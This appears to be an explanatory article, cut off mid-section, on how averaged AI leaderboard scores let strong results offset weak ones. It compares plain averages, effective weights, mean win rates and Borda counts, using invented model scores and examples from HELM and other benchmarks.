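# How averaged AI leaderboard scores let strengths offset weaknesses

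## What does it mean for a leaderboard score to be compensatory?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Most leaderboards combine several benchmarks, since no single set of questions covers mathematics, programming, law and the other things people use language models for. The people who run a leaderboard turn these scores into one ranking using a formula called the *aggregation rule*, which is usually some kind of average.

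When a leaderboard averages benchmark scores, a model can make up for a low score on one benchmark with a high score on another. Aggregation rules that allow this are called *compensatory*. Whether this is harmless depends on what the ranking is for. Letting a strong history score offset a weak chemistry score may be fine for someone who wants help with everyday writing, but not for someone who wants a model to check drug doses.

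### The table behind the ranking

Every such leaderboard starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) represents *n* models and *m* datasets as an *n* × *m* grid of scores between 0 and 1. An aggregation rule is a function that takes this grid and returns an ordering of the models. The grid does not determine which rule to use. The grids the paper analyzes include one with 22 models and the 57 MMLU subjects, from Stanford's HELM evaluation project, and one with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks, from a leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran.

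Three rules for averaging scores are common. *Mean accuracy* is the arithmetic mean of a model's raw scores across benchmarks. *Mean win rate* is the share of other models that a model beats on a benchmark, averaged over benchmarks. A *normalized average* is the mean after rescaling each benchmark's scores, for example so that random guessing scores zero.

The columns of the table are not equally informative. On a *saturated* benchmark, the leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark barely separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, using the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling. If the top models cluster well below any plausible ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated instead, and a new kind of model may spread the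 scores out again. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation isn't always bad, because when every leading model passes a valid test, it may mean that models have mastered the task.

MMLU and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, are familiar cases of saturation. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several frontier models score above 90 on MMLU, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no result on either benchmark. The Indian models in the comparison have their strongest results on these two benchmarks. A developer may also omit a score because of cost or positioning, so a missing score doesn't prove saturation. But a leaderboard that keeps an old benchmark still counts it in the average, even if it barely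 distinguishes between models.

The invented scores below, in percent, will serve as the running example. Benchmarks S1, S2 and S3 are saturated; U1 and U2 are not.

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 96.5 | 98 | 62 | 20 |
| B | 96 | 96 | 97 | 58 | 41 |
| C | 94 | 95 | 95 | 30 | 35 |

The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues gives a rough check on those labels. The index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and worst of the top models divided by the standard error of that gap. It is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is much larger. For a test of *n* items, they approximate the squared standard error of a score *s* by *s*(1 − *s*)/√*n*, using √*n* instead of the usual *n* so that a few enormous test sets don't dominate the comparison.

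Suppose each benchmark has 500 items. On S1 the gap is 0.97 − 0.94 = 0.03 and its standard error is about 0.062, so *R* is about 0.49 and the index is about 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.94 for S2 and 0.74 for S3, compared with less than 0.01 for U1 and 0.09 for U2. Their threshold for high saturation is 0.7. But saturation is a matter of degree, and with 1,000 items instead of 500, the index for S3 would drop to 0.65, which they class as moderate.

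Model B is ahead of C in every column, so ranking B above C requires no trade-off. A leads B on four benchmarks by half a point to four points, but trails it by 21 points on U2. Anyone who ranks one above the other has to decide, knowingly or not, how much the four small leads are worth against the one large deficit. Later sections show how different scoring rules produce different rankings of the models in this table.

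### Exam averages and driving tests

Suppose a course's final mark is the average of two exam papers and the pass mark is 50. A student who gets 80 on one paper and 30 on the other averages 55 and passes, because the high mark compensates for the low one.

Candidates for the British car theory test, by contrast, must pass both of its parts. The UK government lists the pass marks under *Pass mark and test result* as 43 out of 50 for multiple choice and 44 out of 75 for hazard perception, in which candidates watch video clips and respond to developing dangers. Someone who scores 50 on multiple choice and 43 on hazard perception fails with a total of 93, while someone who scores 43 and 44 passes with a total of 87. The candidate who failed must retake both parts.

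A *compensatory rule* aggregates scores so that a high score on one benchmark can offset a low score on another. A *noncompensatory rule* limits or forbids such offsetting. The driving test uses a *conjunctive rule*, the strictest familiar kind of noncompensatory rule, which requires a set minimum on every part. Candidates either pass or fail, and points above the minimum on one part cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Other noncompensatory rules still produce a graded score but make a low result harder to offset.

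### Trade-offs that nobody chose

The problem is older than AI leaderboards. It also arises in composite indicators, the single numbers that governments and international bodies have long used to rank countries by combining such things as income, schooling and pollution. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) proves that a weight in a weighted sum can only express a rate of exchange, meaning how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. Most designers instead treat the weight as a measure of the component's importance.

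Let a model's total be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , where each *x* is a benchmark score and each *w* is its weight. If the model loses one point on benchmark *j*, the total falls by *w*ⱼ. If it gains *t* points on benchmark *r*, the total rises by *w*ᵣ*t*. The two changes cancel when *t* = *w*ⱼ/*w*ᵣ. This ratio, the *trade-off rate*, is the number of points on benchmark *r* that make up for one point lost on benchmark *j*. It contains no *x*, so it is the same however high or low the model's scores are.

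The trade-offs in a leaderboard are implicit in its scoring formula. A designer who takes the plain average of five benchmarks may have no view about how many points of programming are worth a point of law, but the formula still sets the rate at one for one, as it does for all ten pairs of benchmarks. Mean win rates and normalized averages also fix exchange rates, but in wins or rescaled points.

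The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that equal weighting is still a form of weighting, and that it can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the weights. Equal weights on benchmarks can also mean unequal weights on abilities. In the three-model table, S1, S2 and S3 together make up three fifths of a plain average, so if all three test much the same skill, that skill counts three times. Correlation alone can't show whether they do. In the handbook's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but might still reasonably count as two different things.

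To choose weights that respect their meaning as trade-offs, a designer can compare two candidates that differ on only two components and adjust one score until neither candidate seems better. That judgment gives the ratio of the two weights. Weighting five benchmarks takes four such judgments. Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than assigning importance scores, and suspect that this is why standard practice avoids it.

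An average can still be legitimate. A designer might decide, after careful thought, that a point gained on one test should offset a point lost on another. The OECD handbook says that composites can have value even though there is no objective way to set their weights, and it recommends a transparent process and clearly stated aims. The problem is an exchange rate that decides the ranking without anyone having stated or defended it.

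### A higher total with a worse critical score

However the weights are chosen, a model with a higher total score can still be worse where it matters most. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves this for software that reads invoices and bank statements, which can transcribe nearly every character correctly and still drop a minus sign.

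The proposition concerns any weighted mean of two or more scores, where the scores run from 0 to 1 and the weights are positive and add up to 1. Pick any one dimension and call it critical. Then there are two systems, A\* and B\*, such that A\* has the higher total and the lower score on the critical dimension. The proof constructs them:

1. Write *w* for the weight of the critical dimension. At least one other dimension has a positive weight, so *w* is less than 1.
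2. Give A\* a score of 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on all the others. Its total is 1 − *w*.
3. Give B\* the same score *b* on every dimension. Because the weights add up to 1, its total is also *b*.
4. Choose *b* greater than 0 and less than 1 − *w*. Now A\* has the higher total, although B\* scores *b* on the critical dimension and A\* scores 0.

With five equally weighted benchmarks, a system with four perfect scores and a zero averages 80 percent and beats a system that scores 79 percent on everything. Giving the critical benchmark more weight reduces how much the other scores can compensate for a failure on it, but they can still compensate. Even if that benchmark carries 90 percent of the weight, a system that scores zero on it and perfectly on the rest gets 10 percent, and beats a system that scores 5 percent on everything.

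The proposition establishes only that such pairs are possible, not how often they occur on real leaderboards. The extreme scores keep the proof short, but the effect doesn't depend on them. Under equal weights, a model that scores 76 on four benchmarks and 50 on the critical fifth averages 70.8, ahead of a model that scores 70 on all five. The first model's six-point lead on each of the other four benchmarks outweighs its 20-point deficit on the critical one.

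Whoever will use the system also has to judge which dimension is critical, because the mathematics can't identify it. If no dimension is critical, the reversal may do no harm. Lonkar therefore accepts using composite scores to rank systems that have already met each essential requirement separately, but not to decide whether a system has met them.

### Scale, trade-offs and reach

A reader who accepts a total score is trusting more than the trade-offs within it. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) separates three questions that a total combines: whether the component scores share a scale (commensurability), whether the trade-offs among them are acceptable (compensability), and whether the result supports a claim about anything beyond the test (projectibility).

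Scores share a scale if a difference of a given size means the same thing on each component. Converting them all to percentages doesn't achieve this, because five points on a legal benchmark may not represent the same amount of improvement as five points on a quantitative one. *AI Cartography* (2026) lists the commensurability of benchmark totals among the implicit assumptions leaderboards make when they reduce a model's many responses to a single composite score.

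A trade-off can be unacceptable even when the results are measured on the same scale. Reynolds imagines a law firm that wants to use an AI research assistant for two kinds of request, one about whether termination clauses are enforceable and one about how much notice an employee is due. The firm will tolerate defects in at most 3 percent of the memos that remain after a lawyer's review. In Reynolds's invented results, 1 of 200 termination memos is defective, against 18 of 200 notice memos. If the firm received four termination requests for every notice request, the overall defect rate would be 2.2 percent, which is within the limit, but about one notice memo in eleven would be defective. Reynolds keeps the two kinds of request apart for this reason, and treats a citation that leads nowhere as a red line that no number of correct passages can offset.

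Adding benchmarks makes the total score cover more tasks, but it doesn't show how far the results apply beyond those tasks. For example, results from a benchmark that supplies the legal materials with each question may support a claim about similar questions. They give little support to a claim that the model can find the current law itself, because the test never required it to.

Each of these questions needs its own answer. An index with a sound common scale and weights that everyone has agreed on may still not predict performance on a new task. A total may also predict some narrow outcome well even though nobody can say what one point of it measures. Even then, a buyer who cannot accept a failure on one component would need to see that component's score.

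## How does a plain average let strong results hide weak ones?

The simplest aggregation rule is the plain average, or mean accuracy. For a model with scores *x*₁, *x*₂, … , *x*ₘ on *m* benchmarks, it is

*M* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₘ) / *m*

Gordienko and colleagues describe the arithmetic mean as the default way to combine scores in many well-known collections of tests, including MMLU and two older sets of language tasks, GLUE and SuperGLUE. HELM, which once ranked models by win rate, now uses the mean too. *HELM Arabic* (2025), a leaderboard from Stanford CRFM, the research center that runs HELM, compares models by their mean score on seven Arabic benchmarks.

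For the three invented models, the rule gives this ranking:

| Model | Sum of the five scores | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| B | 388 | 77.6 |
| A | 373.5 | 74.7 |
| C | 349 | 69.8 |

### One point for one point

In a plain average, a point gained on one benchmark offsets a point lost on any other, whatever the scores. HELM Arabic includes AraTrust, which tests safety, and MadinahQA, which tests Arabic language and grammar, so under the plain average an extra point on MadinahQA cancels a lost point on AraTrust. The top model, Arabic.AI LLM-X, also had the best AraTrust score, so it did not rank first by offsetting a weak safety score.

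Because the rate is constant, very different improvements can raise the average equally. A's average rises by 0.2 whether it improves from 97 to 98 on S1 or from 20 to 21 on U2, although the first change eliminates a third of its remaining errors on that test and the second eliminates one in eighty.

Under a plain average, even a score of zero does not disqualify a model. If A scored zero on U2, it would still average 70.7 and stay ahead of C, whose lowest score is 30.

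The more benchmarks an average includes, the less any one of them can affect it. A drop of *d* points on one benchmark lowers the mean of *m* benchmarks by *d*/*m*. In an equally weighted average of MMLU's 57 subjects, a model that fell from 90 percent to zero in one subject would lose only 1.6 points overall. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a 2026 position paper on AI agents, cites an experiment in which agent configurations with and without reasoning had similar average scores on a grading rubric but differed by 31 percentage points on clarity.

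A developer who wants to climb such a ranking can therefore choose where to improve. Gordienko and colleagues work out the most efficient way for a model to close a given gap in the mean between it and the leader. The developer multiplies the gap by *m* to get the number of points needed, then trains the model on the datasets with the largest possible gains until the gains add up to that number. A trails B by 2.9 points, so it needs 14.5. If training could raise A's U1 score from 62 to 76.5, A would draw level with B while still getting four out of five U2 questions wrong.

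### What saturated benchmarks add

The three saturated benchmarks supply 291.5 (78 percent) of A's 373.5 points. A would still average 58.3 if it scored zero on both U1 and U2. A is nearly perfect on three tests, fair on the fourth and poor on the fifth, but a reader who sees only its 74.7 average could think it gets about three quarters of the answers right on every test.

But those three benchmarks hardly affect the order. A leads B by a combined 2.5 points on them and by 4 points on U1, but trails by 21 on U2. B is therefore ahead by 14.5 points in total, or 2.9 points when averaged over the five benchmarks.

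If the leaderboard dropped S1, S2 and S3, the averages would fall to 49.5 for B, 41 for A and 32.5 for C. The scores would be 28 to 37 points lower, but the ranking would stay the same. B's lead over A would grow from 2.9 to 8.5 points, because the average would no longer include three near-ties.

Saturation also limits how much a model can gain. A can gain only 8.5 more points on the three saturated benchmarks combined, so even perfect scores on all three would leave it behind B, at 76.4.

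Small differences on saturated benchmarks can still affect the ranking when two models are otherwise close. If A had scored 36 on U2 instead of 20, it would trail B by one point in total on the two unsaturated benchmarks, and its 2.5-point lead on the saturated ones would put it first. Differences of that size on a saturated benchmark may be noise, so the resulting order may be noise too.

### Nominal and effective weight

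Each benchmark in the example has a *nominal weight* of 20 percent, which is its weight in the formula. Model developers often describe their averages by nominal weight. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for instance, reports an average accuracy to which each benchmark "contributes equally". The weights in the formula are equal, but the paper also notes that the average gives different importance to the accuracy gaps on different benchmarks, and those gaps determine the ranking.

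A benchmark's *effective weight* measures how much it contributes to the differences between models' totals. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) traces the idea to work on psychological testing by Stanley and Wang in 1968 and 1970. For a benchmark with nominal weight *w*ᵢ, the effective weight is

*e*ᵢ = Cov(*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, *M*) / Var(*M*)

where the covariance and variance are taken over the models in the table. The weighted scores add up to *M*, so the effective weights add up to 1. A benchmark has a large effective weight if models' scores on it vary widely and tend to rise and fall with the total. If every model scored exactly 96 on a benchmark, its effective weight would be zero, whatever its nominal weight.

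Here are the weights in the running example, in percent:

| | S1 | S2 | S3 | U1 | U2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Effective weight among A, B and C | 5.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 78.0 | 7.3 |
| Effective weight between A and B only | −6.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 | −27.6 | 144.8 |

When all three models are compared, the saturated benchmarks have a combined effective weight of about 15 percent, although their nominal weight is 60 percent. U1 has the largest effective weight because C, the model with the lowest total, scores 28 points below the next model on it. Scores on U2 span 21 points but follow the totals only loosely, since C scores higher than A on U2.

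Without C, U2 accounts for more than the whole difference between the two remaining models. The other four benchmarks now have negative weights because A leads on them but has the lower total. *Ratings and rankings* warns that effective weights can be negative, so they cannot be read as shares of the variance. They also depend on which models are compared, so a benchmark can have little effect on a leaderboard as a whole and still determine which model comes first.

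Giving every benchmark the same spread wouldn't make the effective weights equal either. As *Purely analytic composites* (2026) explains, the variance of a sum includes the covariances between its components as well as their separate variances:

Var(*M*) = Σ *w*ᵢ² Var(*x*ᵢ) + 2 Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ Cov(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of benchmarks. A benchmark that correlates strongly with the others contributes more to the total variance than one that doesn't, even when both have the same spread and the same nominal weight.

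One point on S2 still offsets one point on U1, even though S2's effective weight is 3 percent and U1's is 78 percent, because the nominal weights determine what a point is worth. The effective weights depend on how many points separate the models.

### The HELM Long Context leaderboard

A real leaderboard shows both effects. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published HELM Long Context, which tests how well models handle very long inputs. It has five tasks, with 100 examples each:

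- RULER SQuAD asks questions whose answer is in one of many passages.
- RULER HotPotQA asks questions that require a model to combine facts from several passages.
- En.MC asks multiple-choice questions about the plot of a novel.
- En.Sum asks for a summary of a novel's plot.
- OpenAI-MRCR asks a model to reproduce one particular item from a long conversation, such as the second of several poems about tapirs.

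GPT-4.1 ranked first of eleven models, with a mean score of 0.588. The table shows the components of that mean. The last column gives the results of the covariance formula, calculated from the published scores of all eleven models.

| Task | Scoring method | Lowest score | Highest score | GPT-4.1 | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | string match | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 34% |
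| RULER HotPotQA | string match | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 33% |
| En.MC | exact match | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 17% |
| En.Sum | ROUGE-L | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 5% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | text similarity | 0.099 | 0.256 | 0.214 | 12% |

GPT-4.1 had a mean score of 0.588, but it didn't score close to that on any single task. It answered 97 percent of the questions about novels correctly but scored only 0.214 on MRCR, where three other models did better. The Stanford team calls MRCR a computationally simple task and cites the low scores on it as evidence that models have much room for improvement. Yet GPT-4.1 would still have ranked first if it had scored zero on MRCR. Its mean would have been 0.545, and the runner-up, GPT-4.1 mini, had a mean of 0.530.

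Removing the summarization task leaves all eleven models in the same order, whereas removing any of the other four tasks changes the ranking. Summarization scores span less than 0.07, compared with 0.35 on HotPotQA. Llama 4 Scout scored highest on summarization but finished eighth overall. Gemini 2.0 Flash would fall from third to sixth without SQuAD, and GPT-4.1 mini would fall from second to fifth without HotPotQA. GPT-4.1 stays first whichever task is removed.

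Some of these places are uncertain. The models in second to fifth place have means between 0.530 and 0.519, while an accuracy of 0.8 on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. The low effective weight of summarization is more certain because it comes from the narrow range of its scores.

That range partly reflects the scoring method. ROUGE-L compares a summary with a reference text by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them. A good summary in different words can score low, so 0.174 doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 summarized 17 percent of the novels correctly. The leaderboard averages this number with shares of correct answers as if both measured the same thing. Summarization nominally makes up one fifth of the average, but the choice of metric leaves it with almost no effect on the ranking.

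Scoring methods can matter even when every component is a percentage of correct answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, scored the model Gemma-4 on multiple-choice questions in two ways. Gemma-4 scored 45.7 percent when software extracted the chosen option from its written answer, and 86.6 percent when the evaluators used the probabilities it assigned to the options. In an average of five benchmarks, that difference alone would move the average by about eight points, nearly three times B's lead over A.

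### Weak spots inside a single benchmark

A benchmark's score is itself an average over its questions, so it can hide weaknesses in the same way. If a biology test consists mostly of microbiology questions, for example, a model that knows little other biology could still score well.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure of this problem called Harmony. It estimates how evenly a model's performance is spread across the subdomains of a benchmark:

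1. Divide the questions into *k* subdomains. In the main analysis, an algorithm groups questions for which the model produces similar probability distributions over possible answers.
2. Find the model's accuracy *a*ᵢ on each subdomain and its overall accuracy *μ*, with each subdomain weighted by its share *w*ᵢ of the questions.
3. Give each subdomain a closeness score, *K*ᵢ = exp(−((*a*ᵢ − *μ*)/*b*)²). This is 1 when the subdomain matches the overall accuracy and approaches 0 as the two move apart. The scale *b* depends on how far the subdomain accuracies typically lie from their median, and is never less than two percentage points.
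4. Multiply each *w*ᵢ by *K*ᵢ, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. Call the results *p*ᵢ.
5. Compute the entropy of these numbers and divide by its maximum: Harmony = −(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*.

The result is 1 when all the *p*ᵢ are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain accounts for nearly everything. A low value can mean that the benchmark contains too many questions of one kind, that the model is much better at some subdomains than others, or both.

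The study covered 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models from five families: Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2. Benchmarks with higher average Harmony also had more consistent Harmony from model to model, with a correlation of −0.785 between mean and variance. Part of this correlation arises because Harmony cannot exceed 1, which leaves little room for variation when a benchmark's average is close to 1.

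More direct evidence comes from an experiment that removed questions very similar to others. This usually raised Harmony by making the benchmark more balanced. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, but it changed substantially, and often by a statistically significant amount, on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research. Where accuracy changed, the original score had depended partly on how many near-duplicates the benchmark included.

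The researchers had removed more questions from the less even benchmarks, which could have caused the larger shifts by itself. They repeated the experiment with the same share removed from every benchmark, at five levels from 10 to 50 percent, and the pattern held. When they grouped the questions by the similarity of their text instead of by the model's behavior, the resulting Harmony values correlated at 0.897 with the originals.

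The college physics questions in MMLU show how a single score can hide large differences between topics. Qwen3-8B answered 57.8 percent of them correctly, but it scored 100 percent on solid-state physics and 17.6 percent on a group labeled "Physics Phenomena and Application". Qwen3-4B had almost the same overall score, 58.8 percent, but got 71.4 percent on special relativity, where Qwen3-8B got 50. The whole test has only 102 questions, and these groups are tiny. The 17.6 percent is 3 correct answers out of 17, and on relativity Qwen3-4B answered 10 of 14 questions correctly while Qwen3-8B answered 7. The results are therefore weak evidence about what either model knows of relativity.

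A model with large gaps everywhere can look even under Harmony, because the scale *b* grows with the typical spread. For example, three equally large subdomains with accuracies of 90, 60 and 30 percent give a Harmony of about 0.98. In the published results, Qwen3-8B has a higher Harmony on college physics (0.815) than on college biology (0.784), although its subdomain scores in biology all lie between 80 and 92 percent. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that Harmony is meant to describe how performance is distributed, whereas a variance measures the size of the differences. They recommend reporting it alongside accuracy and don't offer it as a replacement for the subdomain scores.

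*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, a 2025 study of benchmark composition, uses a simpler measure that does respond to the size of the gaps. The study takes pairs of models whose overall accuracies are within five points of each other and averages the absolute differences between their scores in each category. It finds that such pairs can have quite different strengths and weaknesses. With the five benchmarks as categories, this *profile gap* between A and B is 5.5 points, while their means differ by only 2.9 because A's leads partly cancel its deficit.

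Both measures depend on the choice of categories, and an average within a category can hide weaknesses too. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) argues that the topic labels supplied with benchmarks are usually too coarse. It instead breaks scores down by concepts found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into interpretable parts.

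Averaging can also hide changes over time or between conditions. If a model improves on one question as much as it declines on another, its average stays the same. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the results across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks. The median change in the average score was 0.68 percentage points, but the median of the average change per question, ignoring direction, was 6.78 points. Someone who looked only at the averages might conclude that the added text had almost no effect. Reynolds cautions that the 32 comparisons share questions and related models, so they are not independent evidence about evaluations in general.

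### A random task or a five-step job

The best defense of the plain average is that it has a clear meaning for a user whose tasks come in five types, matching the five benchmarks, and who is equally likely to need any of them next. If the benchmark scores are accurate success rates for those types, a model's mean accuracy is its chance of succeeding at the next task. Over 1,000 tasks, this user could expect about 776 successes from B, 747 from A and 698 from C. A's poor score on U2 has the right weight for this user because it counts in proportion to how often such tasks arise.

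For a user with a different mix of work, the same reasoning gives an average that weights each type by its share of the tasks. Suppose a share *q* of the work resembles U2 and the rest is split evenly across the other four types. A leads B by an average of 1.625 points on those four and trails by 21 on U2, so A is the better choice when 1.625(1 − *q*) > 21*q*, which means *q* is below about 7 percent. The plain average sets *q* at 20 percent, so it ranks A second even for someone who seldom needs what U2 tests and would do better with A.

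This defense works only if every score is a success rate, so it doesn't apply to averages that combine ROUGE-L with percentages of correct answers. It also assumes that all failures are equally serious. Most importantly, it assumes that tasks come one at a time and that success at one is useful without success at the others.

Now take a job with five steps, one of each type, which fails if any step fails. An agent might have to find a document, extract the figures, run a calculation, write some code and draft a report, with a mistake at any point ruining the result. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the chance of completing the job is the product of the five success rates:

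| Model | Mean accuracy | Product of the five success rates | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.7% | 0.97 × 0.965 × 0.98 × 0.62 × 0.20 | 11% |
| B | 77.6% | 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.58 × 0.41 | 21% |
| C | 69.8% | 0.94 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.35 | 9% |

The ranking is the same as before, but the gaps are very different. B's mean accuracy is only 2.9 points above A's, yet B finishes the job nearly twice as often. A and C are almost five points apart in mean accuracy but finish the job at nearly the same rate. If A scored zero on U2, it would never finish the job, although its mean of 70.7 would still place it above C.

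Independence is a strong assumption. Some jobs may be easy at every step and others hard at every step, so successes would tend to occur together and completion rates would be higher than these products. But no model can complete the whole job more often than it succeeds at its weakest step, so the completion rate is at most 20 percent for A, 41 percent for B and 30 percent for C. If successes overlapped as much as possible, each model would reach its maximum, and A would come last.

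## Does counting wins instead of averaging scores avoid the problem?

A leaderboard can ignore how far apart the scores are and count only which model beats which. The usual way to do this is the mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over benchmarks. For *n* models and *m* benchmarks, model *i* has a mean win rate of

*W*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ₁ + *v*ᵢ₂ + … + *v*ᵢₘ) / (*m*(*n* − 1))

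where *v*ᵢₖ is the number of models that *i* beats on benchmark *k*. A model that comes first on every benchmark gets 1, and one that comes last on every benchmark gets 0.

Counting wins avoids having to add up scores in different units, but a high place on one benchmark can still make up for a low place on another. Counting wins also gives saturated benchmarks much more influence over the ranking than a plain average does.

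### Why HELM chose win rates

HELM's early general leaderboards, HELM Classic and HELM Lite, ranked models by mean win rate. Their benchmarks use different metrics. HELM Lite, for example, scores some tasks by exact match and some short answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. It scores translations by BLEU-4, which counts short runs of words shared with a reference translation.

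In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues considered averaging the scores. They granted that an average is easy to understand and meaningful on its own, but they thought it dubious to average different metrics. A win, by contrast, means the same thing whatever the units are. They also noted a drawback of win rates, which can't be interpreted in isolation because they depend on the full set of models being compared.

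The HELM Long Context leaderboard, where summarization barely affects the plain average, shows how much counting wins can help. Win rates can also be calculated from the scores Stanford CRFM published. The table compares the effective weights under averaging and under counting wins, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Task | Effective weight in the mean score | Effective weight in the mean win rate |
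|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | 34% | 23% |
| RULER HotPotQA | 33% | 21% |
| En.MC | 17% | 20% |
| En.Sum | 5% | 17% |
| OpenAI-MRCR | 12% | 20% |

With eleven models, a model's wins on a task range from 0 to 10 whatever the metric, so every task spreads the models out about equally. The five effective weights are therefore close to the nominal 20 percent, and summarization affects the ranking more than three times as much as it did when scores were averaged. People who worry that the choice of metric gave summarization too little influence will see this as an improvement, but those who think ROUGE-L differences of a few thousandths are meaningless will not.

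### Points for places

Mean win rate is closely related to the *Borda count*, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781. Each voter ranks the *n* candidates, giving *n* − 1 points to the first, *n* − 2 to the second, and so on down to zero for the last. The candidate with the most points wins. On a leaderboard, the benchmarks are the voters and the models are the candidates.

If no models tie, the points a model gets on a benchmark equal the number of models it beats. Its Borda total is therefore *m*(*n* − 1)*W*ᵢ. Because *m*(*n* − 1) is the same for every model, Borda count and win rate always produce the same order. With ties, the order can depend on how ties are counted. The win-rate formula that Gordienko and colleagues use counts a tie as a win for both models, while other versions count it as a win for neither.

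Some leaderboards use the Borda count directly. Gordienko and colleagues name MTEB as the most notable. It ranks embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare them. Under a Borda count, a model earns a point on each task for every model it outranks, regardless of the size of its lead.

The Borda form also shows that one place lost on any benchmark offsets one place gained on any other. However, the number of accuracy points needed to gain a place varies across benchmarks and across parts of the ranking. In the three-model table, C could go from last to first on S2 by gaining slightly more than 1.5 points, while the same climb on U1 would take more than 32 points.

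### A overtakes B

Here are the numbers of wins for the three invented models:

| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | U1 | U2 | Total wins | Mean win rate | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 74.7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 77.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 69.8 |

B leads on mean accuracy, but A leads on mean win rate, a ranking reversal caused only by the change of scoring rule. A's half-point lead over B on S2 counts as one win, the same as B's 21-point lead over A on U2. C also beats A on U2, so B gets two more wins than A on that benchmark, but A gets one more win than B on each of the other four.

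A could score much lower on U2 without changing its rank, because it is already last there. If it scored zero on U2, its mean win rate would still be 0.8, but its mean accuracy would drop by four points.

Six of A's eight wins come from the saturated benchmarks, S1, S2 and S3. Without those benchmarks, B would have a mean win rate of 0.75, A 0.5 and C 0.25. Dropping them didn't change the order under the plain average, but under mean win rate it puts B back in first place.

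Small improvements on saturated benchmarks can reverse the whole ranking. Suppose C's developers raised its scores to 97.1 on S1, 96.6 on S2 and 98.1 on S3, a total gain of 7.8 points. C would then be first on all three benchmarks and have a mean win rate of 0.7, against 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Its mean accuracy would still be the lowest, at 71.4, because it would correctly answer only 30 percent of the questions on U1 and 35 percent on U2.

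Leads this small may also be due to luck. Suppose the scores in the original table are the models' true success rates, and someone retests A and B on 500 new questions per benchmark. If the two models' errors are independent, B would beat A on S2 about one time in three, while A would almost never beat B on U2. The rule still counts A's lead on S2 and B's lead on U2 as one win each. If B did come first on S2 in the retest and nothing else changed, A and B would tie at 0.7.

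The real scores from HELM Long Context show a milder version of this. When models are ranked by win rate, GPT-4.1 stays first, with 0.92, but GPT-4.1 mini falls from second to fifth, with 0.65, and Llama 4 Maverick rises from fifth to second, with 0.72. GPT-4.1 mini beats Maverick by 0.04 on SQuAD and 0.09 on HotPotQA but trails it by 0.07 on En.MC, 0.007 on MRCR and 0.001 on summarization.

Maverick's lead on En.MC is worth 5.5 wins, while GPT-4.1 mini's larger lead on HotPotQA is worth only 3.5, because more models score between the two on En.MC. The win rate therefore depends on how many other models score close to a model, which has little to do with how good that model is at the task. As with the mean scores, several of these ranks are uncertain.

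### Adding a model can change the order of the others

Adding C to the list doesn't change A's or B's plain average, but it can change their mean win rates. C is another opponent, and the models already on the list don't all beat it equally often.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, analyzed the results of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios (HELM's term for benchmarks or groups of benchmarks). They found that the top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the list included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

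The mechanism is easiest to see with near-copies. Suppose B's developers also submit a slightly worse version of B that scores a tenth of a point lower on every benchmark. B beats it five times out of five. A beats it four times, because the copy still does better than A on U2. Each further copy, a little worse again, adds another five wins for B and four for A. The mean win rates change as follows:

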